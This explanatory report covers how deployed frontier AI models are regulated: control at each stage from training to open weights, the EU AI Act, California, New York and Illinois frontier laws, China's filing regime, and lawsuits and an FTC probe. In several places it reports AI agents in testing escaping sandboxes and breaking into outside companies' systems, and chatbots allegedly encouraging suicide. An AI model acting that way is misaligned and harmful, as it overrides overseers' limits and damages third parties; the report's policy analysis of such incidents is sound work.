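# Regulation of deployed frontier AI models and developers' incentives to restrict them

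## What is a deployed frontier model, and where can it be controlled?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, train these models and sell access through chat apps and programming interfaces. The models increasingly act as agents, with access to people's email, files and business software. Governments have begun to write laws for them, and developers have sometimes voluntarily withheld a model from the public. How much governments or developers can control a model depends a good deal on whether it is on its developer's servers, inside a customer's business, or on a stranger's computer.

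### Terms

Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply before training starts, and several have chosen computing power. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call such thresholds coarse because the relationship between computing power and capability changes as algorithms become more efficient. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year, starting by January 2027.

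The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. It needs other parts, such as an interface, before anyone can use it. In its published answers about the AI Act, the European Commission calls the combination an AI system.

Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to chosen customers or to the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use "internal deployment" only for a system that is available solely within its developer's organisation and already does real work there. Legal definitions can be narrower. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, and giving it to outside testers does not count. The EU AI Act instead defines "placing on the market", which is the first supply in the Union, and "putting into service",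 which includes supply "for own use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). However, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, partly because the Act exempts some research and development.

The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or workplace and runs it there. EU law calls the developer a "provider" and defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. So a hospital that runs a scheduling assistant is a deployer, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is not. One company can be both developer and deployer.

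An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or code. The Commission notes that the term has no legal definition, but that the Act's rules for models and systems still apply to agents. A connector is software that lets a model read from another system or act in it.

### From training to downloadable weights

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. Different parties hold these powers at different stages of a model's life.

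| Stage | Who can see its use | Who can change or stop it | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Developer | Developer | Damage outside the test environment; theft of the weights |
| Internal use | Developer | Developer | Work already built into code and later models |
| Limited preview | Developer; each partner for its own use | Developer; a partner can stop its own use | What partners have learned |
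| Paid interface | Developer; each business for its own product | Developer for the model; the business for its product | Answers already delivered |
| Consumer app | Developer | Developer | Answers that people have acted on |
| Agent with connectors | Developer, deployer and owners of connected systems, each in part | The same three, each in part | Messages sent, money moved, files lost |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | The release |

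Few models pass through every row. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access as separate strategies that a developer can choose according to the risk. Anthropic's Mythos line went through most of them in 2026.

At first, only Anthropic, the developer, could see Claude Mythos Preview, the first of these models. The model's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published by the developer, describes "snapshots" taken at various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. The usual protection at this stage is a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names as the control for the research phase. Sandboxes can fail, so a model can harm outsiders before it is released. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in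 OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until after an audit in July.

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before staff could use it widely, the first time it had done so. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public learned of the model from its system card. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for longer, six months, before releasing it. Employees often work with fewer safeguards than customers do. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can edit experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, while outsiders get none of the signals that a product on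 sale produces, such as user complaints, press coverage and independent research. They add that internal use affects everything the company later sells, because a model that helps to build its successor has shaped it even if the earlier model is later switched off.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. Developers disclose little of this in practice. For example, the section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long, in a document of more than seventy pages.

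In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a similar step in June, opening that model to a small group of "trusted partners". A preview lets a developer learn from real use while the model still has few users. The developer can end a partner's access, but the partner will still know about any flaws it has found with the model.

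Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Nine weeks after announcing it, the company released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights according to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 went to vetted partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, but with safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and pass the dangerous ones to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic kept the two forms in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offered Fable to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply and pass verification.

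Businesses and programmers reach such a model through a paid interface, or API, which sends each request to servers that hold the weights. This is the main form of structured access, and it gives the developer strong powers after release. According to Toh and Jain, the developer can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, cut off a customer, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Within two days of launching Fable 5, for example, Anthropic changed the behaviour of its safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models, and customers did not have to install anything. The developer sees requests and answers but may know little about the product around them. The business that built the product knows its users and can shut the product down, but it cannot alter the model's weights.

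In a consumer app the developer holds both positions. Anthropic's tests found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and the company dealt with most of the problem by rewriting the standing instructions in its own app. A business that uses the API writes its own instructions, so that change does not apply to it. The developer can also take a model out of an app. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscribers' plans would include the model for two weeks, after which they would have to buy usage credits to use it until capacity allowed its return. The reason was a shortage of computing power, but a developer could restrict access in the same way over safety concerns.

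Connecting an agent to other software divides control further. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, an agent that, according to MacRumors, links to a person's apps, suggests what needs attention and completes tasks in the cloud. When such an agent works inside a company, the developer can withdraw the model, the deployer can narrow the agent's permissions, and the owner of a connected system can block its access. Each may see only part of an action. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, observes that a single action may appear as a model call, a tool invocation or an approval event, depending on whose software records it. Wang would give final authority over each action to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences, while leaving developers to restrict dangerous capabilities, which they are likely to notice first. This division makes sense given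 what each party knows, since a developer can seldom tell whether a particular bank transfer is proper. It helps less when agents act quickly, because an agent may have made the transfer before anyone at the deployer looks.

Anthropic keeps its frontier models closed, so the last stage applies to other developers. Some publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download, run privately, adapt to a neglected language or study without asking permission. The developer loses every power on Toh and Jain's list over each downloaded copy. Safety training offers little protection because users can remove it, as one team Toh and Jain cite did with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. The developer's pre-release tests are a poor guide to how altered copies behave, and the people who make those copies can publish them in turn. A government can still pursue a person or company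 that runs a copy if it can find them.

### Regulatory tools

A disclosure rule requires a developer to give information to the public or an authority, but leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. Under SB 53, a large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Every three months by default, it must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

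A required standard governs what a company does as well as what it reports. The EU Act sets standards for "high-risk" AI systems, a category based mainly on what the system is for. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. "Conformity assessment" is the Act's term for showing that a system meets the requirements.

If the law requires approval before release, a model stays off the market until an authority approves it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how this "release gate" could work. Companies would first share the results of their own safety tests, and independent bodies would later run tests. A regulator who found the results unconvincing could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing deployment. The gate would not cover a company's internal use of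 a model unless the law counted that use as deployment.

Inspection lets officials see for themselves what a company does. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and read monitoring data as it arrives. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in California's SB 53, so the state largely relies on developers' reports, whistleblowers and incidents that become known.

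A recall takes a product back after release. The EU AI Act's definition includes disabling a system that deployers already have, and the Act uses a separate term, "withdrawal", for stopping a system that is still in the supply chain. A developer can recall a model that runs on its own servers by refusing requests, though this will affect customers who have built on the model. If the weights have been downloaded, an order can remove the official copy but can do little about the other copies.

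Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. It deters harm only if the company expects to be found responsible and to have the money to pay. By contrast, the state can impose a civil penalty for breaking a rule even when nobody has been harmed.

### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

Any of these measures except liability can also be voluntary. A developer can publish its tests, invite inspectors or withhold a model without being legally required to. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, even Anthropic's own safety framework, its published account of which capabilities it tests for and how it will respond, did not require the company to withhold the model. The AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, is also voluntary, as Wang notes, whereas the EU Act places legal duties on deployers of high-risk systems. A contract falls between a voluntary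 commitment and a legal duty. The partners who received Mythos Preview accepted limits on its use, but an outsider harmed by a breach could not ordinarily enforce those limits.

SB 53 made the voluntary practice of publishing safety frameworks partly binding. The legislature found that the major developers already published these frameworks and that their reporting was uneven. Since the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), every large frontier developer has had to publish a framework and comply with it. The developer still sets the risk thresholds and chooses the safeguards, and it may revise them if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

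## What does it mean to say that frontier models are largely unregulated?

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Two months later Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, said that the American AI industry was "basically not regulated at all". People were still making similar claims in late 2026. These claims differ in meaning, and some are much easier to refute than others.

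### Who makes the claim

In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025), Tegmark compares the rules for AI with those for a sandwich shop. A health inspector must check the kitchen for rats before a shop near Times Square can open, but a company can release superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without inspection or approval. Tegmark said that AI companies enjoy exemptions "that no other companies get" and asked for "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The Future of Life Institute had just graded eight AI companies on safety, and none had scored above a C+. Davies (2025) used the sandwich comparison in a headline, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. The institute's announcement of the grades, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, compares AI with restaurants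 instead.

Tegmark campaigns for stricter rules, but the president of a company that sells AI has made the same complaint, as Dent (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue more narrowly that the US government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. They call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with the shortcuts that programmers take to ship software on time and have to fix later. They want Congress to clean up the existing patchwork of laws and create a new expert agency.

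Some of the industry's critics think "unregulated" is the wrong word. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in November that frontier models are "not exempt from the laws already on the books", while also asking Congress to do more. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), accuses AI companies of seeking rules detached from existing law. Teachout's examples are immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone and a federal override of state laws. On this view, saying that no law applies to AI helps the companies because it makes special rules look like the only alternative to having none. This is a reason for caution about the agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose, although Congress could create one without repealing existing laws.

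Saying that frontier models are largely unregulated can mean at least four things. The broadest claim is that no law applies to them. A second is that laws apply but legislators wrote none of them for these models, which is roughly Ramzanali and Lenhart's complaint about the federal government. A third is that no law sets a binding safety standard, so a company may have to report a risk but never has to reduce it to a given level. A fourth is that nobody has to approve a model before its release, which the sandwich shop illustrates. The first claim can be tested against general law, the second and third against SB 53, the EU AI Act and similar statutes, and the fourth against China's rules.

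### Laws that already apply

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate an AI company without an AI statute because its governing act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

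The FTC opened its current probe of frontier developers in the summer of 2026. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) described it as a broad investigation into the safety of AI systems. In mid-October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The subpoenas came after unreleased models had broken into websites and behaved deceptively or aggressively during tests. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety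 probe*). Individuals at other AI companies also received demands. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC uses these demands to collect evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they do not mean that it has found a violation. If it does sue, its remedies can apply to the model itself. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. However, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. Deception also depends on what a company has told its customers. The owner of a website that an unreleased model attacked may never have bought anything from the developer or read its marketing, so the FTC would probably have to argue unfairness instead.

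Families of people who died after using chatbots have sued under still older law. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who took his own life in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, the Raines must show that OpenAI did not take reasonable care, but strict liability requires them to show only that the product was defective and caused the harm.

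Strict liability covers products, though, and courts have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida departed from that view in a case brought against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had used its companion chatbot before his suicide. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product where they concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the case. Plaintiffs may not need to show that software is a product, because they can sue for negligence, which does not depend on that question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users,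 a verdict that SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls a landmark.

The number of suits against OpenAI has grown, but the rulings in them so far concern procedure. The Superior Court's order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), placed the Raines' case and others in a single coordinated proceeding. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

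One of the coordinated suits comes from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The son's estate has its own suit in federal court, which alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that Adams was spying on him (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause that case because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither the coordination order nor this decision settles whether ChatGPT is defective or caused a death.

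State governments have sued as well, starting with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. On the same day plaintiffs' lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco and said they expect them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation behind the four suits.

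Consumer law can give some force to a voluntary commitment. The states suing OpenAI say it misled the public, and they cite, among other evidence, its pledge to devote a larger share of its computing to safety research, which they say it did not fulfil. A developer that had pledged nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, so consumer law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less unless another law requires it to publish its safety plans.

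Privacy law also applies. The states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and a proposed federal class action filed a day earlier also concerns its acquisition of children's data. A privacy regulator can act much faster than a court hearing a damages claim. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy under the EU's general privacy law. Its objections included the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data and missing age checks. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks while it made changes. Privacy objections like these would do little to restrict a model that handled personal data properly but wrote malware.

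Computer-crime law covers a person who uses a model to break into someone else's system. It is harder to apply when nobody intended the break-in, because the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. OpenAI's engineers did not at first understand what their agents were doing to Hugging Face, so a prosecutor could struggle to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The states have instead cited the incident in their consumer suits as an example of "rogue" agents, and Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

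Many laws therefore cover frontier models, and Tegmark is wrong if by "exemptions" he means that AI companies don't have the legal duties that other businesses have. But most of these laws are enforced only after someone has been hurt.

### The limits of acting after harm

A person who sues for damages must show that the defendant caused an injury. Suicide often has several causes, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on causation and the facts of each case. Causation could be even harder to prove after an attack with a biological weapon, because the attacker's crime would be a more direct cause of the victims' injuries than anything the developer did. The attacker might also have consulted several models and textbooks, and the developers might hold the only records of what their models contributed.

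Other harms are spread so widely that no victim has much reason to sue alone, as when bad tax advice costs a million people $50 each. Class actions and suits by attorneys general exist partly for this situation. They work less well for the damage to critical thinking that the states also allege, because it is hard to say how much any user has lost.

A catastrophe raises a different problem because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $500 billion, so its expected liability is at most $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm to others. Damages could not close that gap even if courts always held the right party responsible.

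General law can sometimes apply before harm occurs. The FTC can act when injury is only likely, courts can order a company to stop, and a company may change a design before anyone sues because it fears a large verdict. But an official or plaintiff has to learn of the danger in time, and none of these laws specifies what a developer must test before releasing a model.

### Approval before release

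In China, some releases require approval. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most general-purpose chatbots.

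The company submits its assessment with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The regulator's provincial office reviews these documents and tests the model before the national office decides. A service that uses a model already on file can use a simpler registration process. The procedure is legally a filing and not a licence, but companies wait for it to finish before opening a chatbot to the public, so it works much like approval. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

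Most of the checks concern a model's output. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. Assessors ask at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Assessors also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen training data items, and 96% of them must pass.

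These tests would miss much of what worries people such as Tegmark. The same document tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these abilities. Asking a chatbot questions also gives little idea of what an agent will do with access to a company's email and servers. The 2023 measures also leave out models that a company uses only internally, keeps for research or offers only abroad. China has shown that a government can require approval of public AI services on a large scale, but its procedure mainly serves to control content.

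Tegmark's comparisons involve two kinds of approval, one for the producer and one for each product. A health inspector checks a sandwich shop's kitchen, after which the shop can invent new sandwiches without further approval, whereas the FDA approves each new medicine. In the United States, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company then runs trials, usually in three phases, and the FDA decides whether they show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. Aviation combines both kinds of approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, the maker's production system and the airworthiness of each aeroplane, and a major change to the design needs further approval.

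Opponents reply that these are poor templates for regulating general-purpose software. A trial can measure whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a language model, and the same answer may help a student or a criminal. Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, while the FDA's target for a standard drug review is about ten months. Requiring approval could favour large companies that can afford it and keep useful tools from people who need them for protection. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay responding to proposals for regulating frontier AI, describes a delicate balance between defending society and empowering society to defend itself, and argues for openness and broad consultation.

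Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Doctors can lawfully prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has never examined, so approval does not require a complete list of uses. Since 2022, American law has also let medical device makers seek advance approval for planned changes, including those to AI software. A regulator of frontier models could ask narrower questions than whether a model is safe, such as whether it gives serious help to someone making a pathogen and whether its safeguards withstand attacks by experts. It could also inspect a developer's procedures, as a health inspector inspects a kitchen, so that each update would not need its own review.

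The lack of agreed tests is a harder problem. A health inspector can look for rats, but researchers have no comparable way to recognise a model that will behave badly after release. The regulator may also know much less than the company. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would face a similar difficulty, since a developer's staff can study a model for months before outsiders see it.

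An approval requirement that began at release would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Drug regulation may be a better precedent here than the sandwich shop, because the FDA starts supervising before the first human trial, often years before the first sale.

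## What do the laws written for frontier models require?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for companies that develop frontier models. All four laws require these companies to assess severe risks, write down how they manage them and report serious incidents. None requires official approval before a company releases a model. The EU's law covers more models and more kinds of harm than the others, and it is the only one that expressly lets officials order a model off the market.

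### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The basic duties apply to models trained with about 10^23 operations or more, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of its training data. A company that releases a model's weights under a free and open licence can skip the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

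Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that a highly capable model will cause widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can place a model in this tier even if its training used fewer operations than the Act's threshold of 10^25. Providers in this tier must also evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

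The duty to mitigate partly rebuts the claim that no law sets a binding safety standard, because a provider that found a serious risk and only reported it would break the Act. But the Act sets no limit on how much risk may remain, and CSIS notes that it does not detail specific measures.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests each model against that level and reports the results to the AI Office when it brings the model to market. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is the closest the four regimes come to banning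 the release of dangerous models, although the company itself sets the level and judges the risk.

The Code also requires evaluation by outside experts, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. Companies objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act, which leaves outside evaluation optional. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

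These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An inquiry normally starts with a request for information, and the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. If the documents do not settle the matter, officials can test the model themselves or appoint experts to do it. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

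It has few people to do this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). New York and Illinois then adopted much of SB 53's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

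All three laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The deaths that families blame on ChatGPT fall outside this definition because each is a separate incident.

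A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

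Companies that train a frontier model but have revenue of $500 million or less face lighter requirements. They must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and fail to report a disaster without risking fines under those clauses.

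New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul wrote at the time that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole article with one modelled on SB 53 and dropped the ban. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

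Unlike California, New York will have a new office to run its law, within the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, the Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication. From January, a large developer must file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is only a registration requirement, since the Act does not let the office refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

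Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Registration and incident reporting start in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on the developer's premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

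Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the company has complied with the framework and disclosure requirements. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough or whether a model is safe. A clean report would therefore show that the company had followed its own framework, which is more useful to know if the framework is strong.

California and Illinois forbid retaliation against staff who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a violation. New York's legislature removed similar protections from RAISE, and CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity.

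| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
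| Publication | Full reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed to limit risk | Framework, plus a risk summary with each new model | Same as California | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger |
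| Outside review | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose its extent | Same as California | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Internal deployment | Disputed | Framework must cover it; confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |

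The tenfold difference in computing thresholds greatly affects how many models exceed them. In May 2026, public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers may be higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used.

### A serious incident on 1 February 2027

Suppose a large developer sells a model in the EU and all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers learn that an agent running on the model has escaped their control and damaged software shared by hospitals in Chicago and Lyon. The damage has killed a patient in each city. Loss of control that causes a death is a "critical safety incident" in all three states, and a death is a "serious incident" in the EU.

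If the agent still threatens patients' lives, all three state laws give the company 24 hours, until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. If the damage amounts to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the EU Code gives the company two days, until Wednesday 3 February, to tell the AI Office. The company must tell the new office in New York, and the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois, by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

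The remaining deadlines are longer. The Code allows ten days for reporting a death, so if the disruption to the hospitals was too minor for the two-day rule, the AI Office might not hear of the incident until 11 February. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services might not hear of it until 16 February.

The company and officials could also disagree about when the reporting period began. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's engineers saw traffic well before they understood it, lawyers could argue over the date under either test.

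If the agent had instead stolen customer records from a retailer and hurt nobody, the Code would require the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, by 6 February. The three states would probably receive no report, because their definitions cover theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only on a catastrophic scale. Their one other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and does not come from a test designed to provoke it.

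The public would learn little from the state reports in either case. All three states exempt them from freedom-of-information requests and will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, California from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

### The first enforcement test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported a similar case, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had apparently treated the access as part of the exercise.

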